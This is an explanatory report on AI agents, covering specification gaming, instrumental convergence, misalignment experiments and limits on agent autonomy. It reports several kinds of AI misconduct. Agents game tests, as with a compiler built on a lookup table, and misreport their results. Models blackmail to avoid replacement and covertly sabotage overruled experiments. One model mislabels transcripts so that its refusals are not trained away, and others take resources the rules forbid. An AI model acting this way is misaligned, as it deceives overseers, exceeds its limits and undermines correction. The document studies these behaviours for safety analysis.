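One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a processor can run. During one search, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the correct outputs in a table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. That version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. As in the first calculation about search size, the exploit outscored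 the honest work. The search software compared only visible scores, so it kept the lookup table and dropped the genuine compiler.

Such deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The paper calls this reward hacking, which is a stretch, because a programmer who lacked the skill for the task would leave the same gap. Either way, a developer who relies on the test report will think the software works better than it does.

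Zhao and colleagues also tried two obvious remedies. Longer searches did not close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse. Showing the agents tests of combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and made little difference on several others.

Research tasks make it possible to compare invention and gaming directly. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks. Each model attempted every task three times, with 2 to 12 hours to improve a piece of software or an AI model. The researchers took each model's best attempt at each task, 252 in all, and had another AI model classify how it worked. They then checked every supposedly novel solution by hand.

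| Kind of solution | Number out of 252 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Several known techniques layered together | 111 | 44% |
| Shortcut that exploits the evaluation | 16 | 6.3% |
| Genuinely novel approach | 3 | 1.2% |

When these agents departed from standard methods, they were about five times as likely to have found a loophole as a new method. The ratio is rough because the researchers set a high bar for novelty and one model, GPT-5.5, found half of the loopholes.

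*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found similar unevenness when it tested models on 21 text games with planted flaws of four kinds. How readily a model exploited one kind of flaw did not predict how readily it exploited another. Rates also varied widely within a kind, because some planted bugs were easier to find. An owner therefore cannot measure a model's rate of exploitation once and use that figure for every job.

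### How creative current systems are

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 papers on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. Of the 372 results, 63% solve the problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI says a single agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt (Slashdot, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*, 2026). Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee who worked with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis.

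Only 21% of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, so the models don't seem to succeed by brute force, trying cases until one breaks a conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed open problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

Specialists found the proofs inventive. *The Mathocalypse*, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Roman Sauer calls two of the solutions "deeply creative". Both replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field, a trick Sauer had used himself. The model applied it to two problems that Sauer thought could not be more different. Much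 human mathematics also advances by finding unexpected uses for known tricks, so reusing a trick can still be creative.

By contrast, when Hong tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), none met the standard for an employee on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. In the earlier experiment on training techniques, the best result was only 15% of the improvement that human researchers had published, and it seemed to come from copying older methods.

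Part of the difference is that OpenAI used an unreleased mathematical model, whereas Epoch used publicly available ones. The scoring probably matters more. A proof is either valid or not, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate for Lean, a program that checks every step. A checker like this leaves little for a search to exploit. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians intended, but once it does, a bigger search can only find more true theorems. A research project has no such checker, so the researcher has to judge on weak evidence whether an idea deserves another week of work.

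Several studies find that agents fail at this kind of judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which describes a similar trial run by Epoch in October, found that models could propose promising directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of its test runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing.

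In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the questions behind two unpublished papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had started with ideas that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them early based on poor or artificial data. The agents' own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the reviewers later raised, and the agents responded by adding caveats. The team could not agree on whether the agents lacked creativity or had committed to a conclusion too early. The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the versions they read, so it cannot settle the question.

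Trehan and Chopra (2026) had reported something similar in January, after three of their four attempts to automate a research paper failed. The recurring faults they listed included weak scientific taste and a bias towards whatever was standard in the training data.

These agents generate ideas well enough but search badly among them when they have no indication of which is best. That limits how inventive they are in open-ended work, but an unoriginal plan can still do harm, and it can surprise an owner who has simply overlooked the possibility. Lookup tables are familiar to programmers, for example, as are hidden-city tickets to frequent flyers. An agent trained on much of what people have written can draw on many such tricks that any one owner has never heard of.

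### Invention with and without action

The argument against agents depends on creativity and action being worse together than apart. We can test this with the Madeira ticket. If an inventive adviser suggests the ticket, the traveller remembers the suitcase and declines. An unimaginative agent that can only buy direct flights from a fixed list may buy one for the wrong Friday, but the traveller can anticipate that mistake and set a rule against it. An inventive agent buys the Madeira ticket, and the traveller doesn't discover the problem until baggage claim.

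How much risk autonomy adds to an inventive system depends on how well people judge the plans they read. Suppose the system settles on a harmful plan in 10 jobs out of 1,000. If it acts on its own, all 10 plans cause harm. If it only advises, and the person reading its plans catches 90% of the harmful ones, one causes harm. If the person catches only 20%, eight cause harm, and separating advice from action has achieved very little. The higher rate fits a short plan with a familiar kind of flaw, while the lower rate fits a program of 50,000 lines, because almost nobody will read it before running it.

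Being able to act also makes a system's search more inventive. Codex could fill its lookup table only because it could run the test programs through a working compiler and record the output. The two models that repeated their training runs needed processors to do so. An adviser that could only write text might have described either trick, but it could not have tried variations until one scored well. Giving a system more ways to act expands both the plans it can discover and the plans it can carry out, so a developer cannot assess the risks of creativity and action separately and add them up.

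A system can do enormous damage without being inventive, as Knight Capital's trading router did. And an adviser that can't act is safer only if the person using it wants to avoid harm. Someone who wants to cause harm will welcome its most destructive idea and carry it out. The case for keeping invention and action apart is therefore about preventing accidents, and it is strongest when the plans are short enough for someone to understand.

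### Whether better models game less

Many people in the field would answer that specification gaming happens because a system isn't intelligent enough to work out what people mean. The system steering the boat in the lagoon had no concept of a race. A modern language model can infer that someone who asks for a compiler wants to compile new programs, and that a traveller with a suitcase wants to arrive with it. On this view, flaws in a literal score will matter less as models get better at interpreting what people mean.

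There is good evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in models that scored higher on a standard exam of general knowledge, even though weak and strong models passed about the same share of visible tests. In the games with planted flaws, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used few exploits and won many games honestly. OpenAI reports that, on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra caused fewer harmful side effects than any other leading model it tested. It also says the model is more likely to respect limits that a user's settings imply but don't state. A model that considers what its owner would approve of is in effect searching with a better score, one that includes things the original score left out.

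But a model can understand an intention and still act against it. The two models in Epoch's experiment repeated their training runs even though their transcripts showed that both recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Owen and Bye leave open how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion or incoherence, but a lack of information about what the researchers wanted is a poor explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating, was also one of the most capable models of its time.

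A likely reason is training, in which developers reward models for results that a program or a person has scored. Where the scoring had flaws, models were rewarded for exploiting them. Models learn what people want by reading a great deal of text, but they develop a tendency to act on that knowledge only if the rewards favour it, and the people who design those rewards also struggle to foresee loopholes.

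Some of the improvement in newer models will only offset the extra computing power that people give them, because a larger search is more likely to turn up an exploit. Under the simple assumptions of the first calculation, a model that proposes exploits a tenth as often, in one plan in 10,000, still has a 63% chance of choosing one if its owner lets it search 10,000 plans. Developers can reduce the overall risk if the model also uses its grasp of people's intentions to choose between plans, since an exploit that it recognises and marks down no longer has the highest score. On current evidence, models do this more often than their predecessors did, but not reliably enough for an owner to stop checking.

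## Why a harmless goal can produce unwanted subgoals

Some resources and conditions help with almost any goal. Suppose the traveller asks the booking agent to watch fares to Lisbon for a month and buy a ticket once the price drops below 200 francs. If someone switches the agent off in the second week, before the price has dropped, it will buy nothing. It would also do better with a bigger budget and more fare data. The same goes for an agent that looks for a cheap sofa or monitors a laboratory freezer. None of these requests tells the agent to keep itself running or to get more money, but a capable planner would find that both raise its chance of success.

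The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm, because sufficiently advanced systems would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep anyone from altering their goals "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012) called this idea instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some subgoals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (goals an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, better reasoning and information, better technology, and resources.

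Each of these has exceptions, many of which Bostrom gives. Staying in operation helps only if the goal extends into the future. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and acquiring resources may take more effort than they are worth. But a modest goal doesn't reliably prevent these subgoals. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources to keep checking that it had made 32. It would stop only if checking had some drawback or it had something better to do.

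### The shutdown calculation

A small example shows why random goals tend to favour staying on. An agent can allow its owner to shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among three others. Draw the value of each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the best one lies behind staying on three times in four. With $n$ outcomes behind staying on, the probability is

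$$\frac{n}{n+1},$$

or 99% when $n$ is 99. The agent places no value on survival as such. It stays on because that is usually the way to whatever it values most.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general version. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that move the agent between them and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They define the power of a state $s$ as how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

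$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is, and the fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in any of three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

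The theorem makes "most goals" precise by taking any reward function and shuffling which states get which rewards. If the options that follow one action include a copy of those that follow another, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the first action better as make the second better. In the small example, four different values can be assigned to four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of these the highest value can be reached by staying on. The result therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the reward distribution. The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

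This result is about optimal behaviour, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli partly removed that restriction in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which covers any decision-maker whose choice can be redirected by changing its settings. One of their examples is a simple rule whose setting is a number from one to six. It chooses option A if the number is one and option B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, but that doesn't show which setting a given machine has.

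The same gap separates the theorem from any real AI system. Developers choose training tasks and rewards rather than picking goals at random, and training makes some goals far more likely than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower others. Their theorem shows that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal should expect it to have a reason to avoid shutdown, but the people who train an agent do know something about its goal.

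For an agent with a definite job, we don't need to count how many goals favour staying on. The fare-watching agent can buy the ticket only while it is running, so it has a reason to keep running regardless of what most other goals would favour. Whether it acts on that reason depends on whether anything else it values outweighs it.

### From useful to pursued

Intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power with it, as Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019. In their view, fears of AI takeover project human nature onto machines. People want to dominate because evolution shaped them as social animals, and an AI system has no such history. But the argument from convergence doesn't depend on a lust for power, which is why Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive". He points out that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in tax returns,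 yet they fill them in because not doing so would get in the way of many other things they want.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises a harder objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

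The shutdown example can include such scruples. Let the four values be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose that staying on against the owner's wishes costs the agent $c$ on the same scale, because it also gives weight to the owner's instructions. It now stays on only if the best of the three outcomes beats shutdown by more than $c$, which happens with probability

$$\tfrac{3}{4}-c+\tfrac{c^4}{4}.$$

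A penalty of 0.25 for defying the owner lowers the probability from 75% to about 50%, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to about 27%. A strong enough aversion to defying the owner would eliminate the problem, so the risk depends heavily on whether developers can instil one.

Thorstad also objects to the theorem's reliance on counting states. His example replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. The theorem then implies that most goals favour going there. If one replies that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do, and the original argument about shutdown loses its support too. This is a good objection to using the theorem to predict what agents will do. It weakens the case of the fare-watching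 agent less, because that agent needs to stay on for a reason unrelated to counting states.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that power is a convergent subgoal in several precise senses, but also that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they bring. If one option brings money and another brings influential friends, nobody can tell which brings more power without knowing the agent's goal. The claim that power is a convergent subgoal is more predictive when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since that would serve almost any goal better than the alternatives. It is therefore most informative about systems far more capable than today's, which nobody can yet test.

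### Carlsmith's conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith narrows the argument to systems with three properties. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives compact definitions of them:

| Condition | Meaning | Can a system that only answers have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, strategy or persuasion | Yes |
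| Agentic planning | It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world | No: it can write a plan but not carry it out |
| Strategic awareness | Its model of the world represents fairly accurately what gaining and keeping power would achieve | Yes |

A chatbot trained on history and business books can explain what someone could do with control of a company's bank account. But it has no means of taking control and no objective that lasts beyond its reply. Developers can add both with a harness, without retraining the model.

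Today's agents meet these conditions unevenly. They plan and act over hours or days, and they clearly know what money and access are for. They outperform people most in mathematics, which brings less power than strategy or persuasion would. But small versions of the problem can appear even when agents don't fully meet all three conditions, and researchers have looked for them.

### The blackmail experiments

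In June 2025 Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for a model acting as an agent and working against the people it is supposed to serve. The researchers placed 16 models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers, in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model had access to company emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair.

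Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models took an action that would have led to an executive's death.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and the researchers largely agreed. They had deliberately left the models only a choice between failing and causing harm, and they described the lethal scenario as "extremely contrived". A real company would usually give an agent other ways to object. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents will blackmail anyone, but they do show that the models' training had not ruled out blackmail when it was the only plan that worked.

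It is less clear that the models were reasoning as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The researchers wrote at the time that the models had "calculated it as the optimal path". A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) instead favoured the explanation that Claude had treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it with an AI that turns on its makers, as in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. In one experiment, training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

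If this explanation is right, the experiments are weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than they first appeared. The blackmail victim would be no better off, because the harness sends the email whether the model wrote it as strategy or as fiction. But the cause matters for future models, because better planning should make calculated blackmail more common, while better training data should make imitation of bad fiction less common.

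### Tests closer to ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven routine technical jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget, rather than on dramatic scenarios. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually prohibited, such as taking credits from another team. The models took such a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

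The experimenters changed one condition at a time, which makes their results more informative than the overall rate:

| Change to the job | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot succeed | Up from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210 |
| The instructions stress that success is critical | No change |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it no longer helps | 7.6 percentage points lower than when it is permitted and helps |

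This is roughly what the theory predicts. Models took resources when it was useful, and most often when nothing else would finish the job. In most of the confirmed cases, the model had tried the official procedure first. When the budget job could not be done properly, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, providing an approved way to report the obstacle reduced the number of runs with shortcuts from 13 of 18 to 4. The researchers found no sign of coherent plans against users, and nothing in these jobs would have let a model gain lasting power.

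Other experiments have reported models resisting shutdown, though later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for misbehavior in newer models. In one scenario, an AI company overruled its research agent's ethical objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, altered or halted the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. The researchers had refined the scenario on a few models until it produced failures, so they warn against using these rates to rank developers.

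Their most striking result concerns a convergent subgoal, preserving one's own goals. They asked models to label whether Claude had followed an order in transcripts where it had refused on ethical grounds. When told that an accurate label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When the consequences were reversed, it did so in 16.7%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 were 74.4% and 3.3%. A clerical task was enough to make the models try to influence how a company trains its models. Adding the option to decline cut Mythos Preview's rate to 4.4%, so much of the behaviour depended on having no acceptable alternative. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen refusals that reflect values Claude tends to defend.

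All these results are hard to interpret if models can tell they are being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be under evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the 8 where it voiced no suspicion. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear statements of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

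Recognizing a test could also bias a model's results in either direction. The model might behave well in order to pass, or badly because it takes the situation for fiction. Some evidence supports the first possibility. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which researchers altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then misbehaved more.

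### How training changes the picture

Many sceptics think training decisively answers this argument, because if developers can shape what a system pursues, they can also shape it not to grab resources or defy its owner. The best evidence for this comes from the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on the test, never resorting to blackmail.

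Training also changes the tendency in less predictable ways. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested successive versions of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, on 76 prompts about deception, self-copying and similar behaviour. An AI judge found such reasoning in 25% of answers before the model was trained on preferences and 38% afterwards. The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct solutions to checkable problems. The rate peaked at 46% early in that stage and ended at 12%. A second judge often disagreed with the first, especially at the peak, and the prompts tested what the model wrote, not what it would do. But the results count against the idea that rewarding success makes a model steadily more power-seeking.

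So the sceptics are right that a trained model's goals are not a random draw, but developers may still not get the goals they intend. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training still consisted of conversations, and it carried over poorly to situations in which the model could act. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and the model said it would not, giving sensible moral reasons. That answer is encouraging, but models that would have given similar answers have blackmailed fictional engineers.

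Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. Training Claude to give carefully reasoned advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked better. Anthropic says its methods cannot yet rule out Claude taking catastrophic actions on its own initiative.

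### Why short jobs help

A final objection is that most agents have no time to benefit from power. An agent that books one flight in ten minutes has no use for a second payment card or a better data centre. The theory supports this. In Turner and colleagues' model, an agent that optimises only for its next reward has no general tendency to keep its options open, and Bostrom's argument that agents will tend to preserve themselves applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future.

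Short jobs limit how much an agent could gain, but they don't stop it from taking something. In *Instrumental Choices*, some models took another team's budget when they needed it, even though the jobs were short. Agents are also getting longer jobs, such as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days. An owner can remove much of the incentive by giving an agent a narrow task and ending the session when it is done. This works for a single booking, but not for watching fares for a month, because the agent has to keep running.

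## Degrees of autonomy and limits on what a system may do

The owner of an agent that watches fares may allow it only to send an alert when the price drops, or may let it buy the ticket without asking. Many arrangements lie between these two, and researchers have built scales to rank them by degree of autonomy.

### Who controls the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control they give an AI model over how a program runs. In the table, "function" means a piece of code that does one job, such as searching for fares.

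| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect what the program does next | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between preset paths | How functions work | When they run |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the inputs to it | What the functions do | How to carry them out |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
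| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing | The whole process |

A travel company could use all five levels. At the lowest, the model only writes a paragraph about Lisbon for the company's website. At the router level, the model reads a customer's message and sends it to refunds or to sales. With a tool call, the model fills in the airports and dates for a fare search. A multi-step agent, like the booking agent, decides whether to search again, pay or stop. A fully autonomous agent can write and run a new search program if an airline redesigns its site and the fare search breaks.

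Mitchell and colleagues see the most important change at the top level. Below it, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can block it from communicating with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and can open a security hole that no developer foresaw. But people can still control where that code runs by confining it to a closed-off environment, called a sandbox. For example, a program can't email anyone from a computer with no network connection.

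### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user instead of the program. Its examples for all the levels use the same model, software, computer and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator, who does the planning and most of the work. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code. At the next level, the user is a collaborator, who shares the work with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it, may keep the data analysis, and can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time. A consultant may not be able to take over tasks. The agent leads and asks for advice, for instance on whether its references are reliable,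 and the user can request changes but can't make them directly. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or wants permission for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch.

The agent is equally capable in all five versions, which is why Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice. Developers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple job. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent that can use only a calculator does large volumes of sums in the background with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy but almost no affordances. Because autonomy doesn't rise automatically with capability, people can limit an agent's autonomy without making it less capable.

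Capability still matters, because an agent that gets most steps wrong won't finish much unattended. This complicates the autonomy test that Feng and colleagues propose. Evaluators first run the agent on a task without help, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. If it falls short, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds. But an agent that stops because it cannot work out how to continue could end up at the same level as one that stops because its developers told it to ask. Giving the first agent a better model would raise its level even if nobody had chosen to give it more autonomy.

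### One number hides several settings

An agent's level of autonomy is not enough to determine how much damage it could do. For example, a company might run one system that helps employees manage customer records and acts only on command, and another that invents chess puzzles by writing and running its own programs overnight. The owner of an agent has to decide at least which actions it may take, for how long, with what resources, and who approves them.

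| Setting | Records assistant | Puzzle agent |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Any change to the live records, including permanent deletion | Any code, inside a sandbox |
| Duration | One command at a time | All night |
| Resources | Administrator access to the whole database | One processor, no network and no money |
| Approval | An employee requests each command | Nobody |

The records assistant ranks at the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale and in the middle of Mitchell and colleagues', while the puzzle agent ranks at the top of both. Yet if an employee asks the assistant to clear out old accounts and it misinterprets "old", the company could lose all its customer records. As long as the sandbox contains it, the puzzle agent can only waste some electricity and produce bad puzzles.

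Expected harm is roughly the number of actions, times the chance that each goes badly wrong, times the loss when it does. Suppose employees give the assistant 10 commands a day, one command in 10,000 wipes the database, and a wipe costs two million francs. The expected loss is 2,000 francs a day. If the puzzle agent takes 50,000 actions a night and one in 100 wastes 0.01 francs of computing, the expected loss is five francs a night. Autonomy mostly raises the number of actions that nobody checks, while permissions determine how much each mistake can cost.

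Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, try to capture these differences by scoring an agent from one to three on each of 12 dimensions. These include the agent's autonomy, its authority to act, the number of systems it can reach, how many people a failure would affect, and whether anyone can undo its actions. A three on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset it.

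Averages can mislead. Suppose the records assistant scores three for the reach of a failure and for irreversibility, while the puzzle agent scores three for autonomy and for running in a continuous loop. Both score two for authority to act and one for everything else, so both average 1.42, which is below the 1.5 at which the framework treats an average as medium risk. The rule about single high scores correctly moves the assistant into the high-risk tier, but it moves the puzzle agent there too. A company that followed it would put as much effort into supervising an agent that solves chess puzzles as into protecting its customers' records. No scoring rule that treats dimensions one at a time can avoid this problem, because the danger comes from how they combine.

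### Limits and what each leaves open

Engineers have long followed the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. The fare-watching agent has to read fares and pay an airline, and it can do both without access to its owner's inbox. Narrow permissions are probably the most dependable limit, because an agent can't use access it doesn't have, no matter what it plans or who hijacks it.

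Limits on what a system may do are weak because they usually apply to one action at a time. Mitchell and colleagues point out that operations that each seem safe can combine in harmful ways. For example, an agent that may read a calendar and open web pages could leak the calendar by writing its contents into the web addresses it requests. Permissions are also hard to narrow for an agent that works by looking at a screen and clicking. It can do much of what a person at the keyboard can, and other software may be unable to distinguish its actions from the person's.

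A spending cap works even when nobody foresaw what the agent would buy, but it has to cover total spending. With a limit of 250 francs per purchase, an agent can still spend 10,000 francs in 40 purchases, and a company running 20 copies of an agent needs a cap on their combined spending. Knight Capital lacked such a cap. A spending cap doesn't prevent harms that involve no spending, such as an email that insults a client.

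Owners can also make actions reversible. An agent can save its emails as drafts, move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them, or hold a fare before buying it. This lets the agent work without interruption, but someone has to notice a mistake while there is still time to undo it. If an airline refunds tickets only within 24 hours and the owner checks the bookings once a week, the owner will be in time to get a refund for about one wrong booking in seven. Some effects also remain after the correction, since people who read a post before it was deleted can still remember it.

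Time limits reduce the number of steps an agent can take and how much it could gain from extra power. These limits are less restrictive than they appear, because an agent can often do several hours of human work in a one-hour session. An agent may also leave something running after its session ends, such as a scheduled program or a standing order at a bank.

An owner can set all of these limits, but a stranger who deals with the agent can't see them. To address this, Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that would give the highest level at which a particular agent may operate with particular software in a particular environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that it behaves at that level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would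 then run its own private tests. The certificate would need renewal if the developer gave the agent new software or moved it to a new environment.

The need for frequent renewals could make the scheme unworkable. Developers change models and software constantly, and customers seldom set up the same agent in the same way, so the outside body would have to test an enormous number of combinations or accept that many certificates are out of date. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only in unfamiliar situations. And a certificate for autonomy does not show that a system is safe, since the records assistant would easily qualify for the lowest level.

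### Staged autonomy in Utah

Utah has tried something similar with Nolla Health, a startup whose AI prescribes acne treatments. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months of relief from certain state rules, but only for the activities in its proposal. Changes to the proposal require written approval and the signatures of all parties. Normally anyone who practises medicine in the state needs a licence, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

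The pilot began on October 5, 2026. Adults with mild to moderate acne answer a questionnaire and photograph their faces, and the system recommends a treatment. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), it can choose only from preapproved treatments, and for now it offers only medicines that patients apply to the skin. Human clinicians handle anything else. Physicians' control over the prescriptions loosens in three stages, which the company set out in a post that ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes:

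| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient receives it | Four weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case after the AI has issued the prescription | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample | None given |

Given these minimum lengths, the third stage can't begin before December 28. Accounts of the later checks differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. The company's post promises a review of every case at least weekly, then a monthly review of a 10% sample plus every case that involves a side effect or that the system passes to a clinician. The interval between reviews determines how long a patient might use the wrong cream before a doctor sees the prescription.

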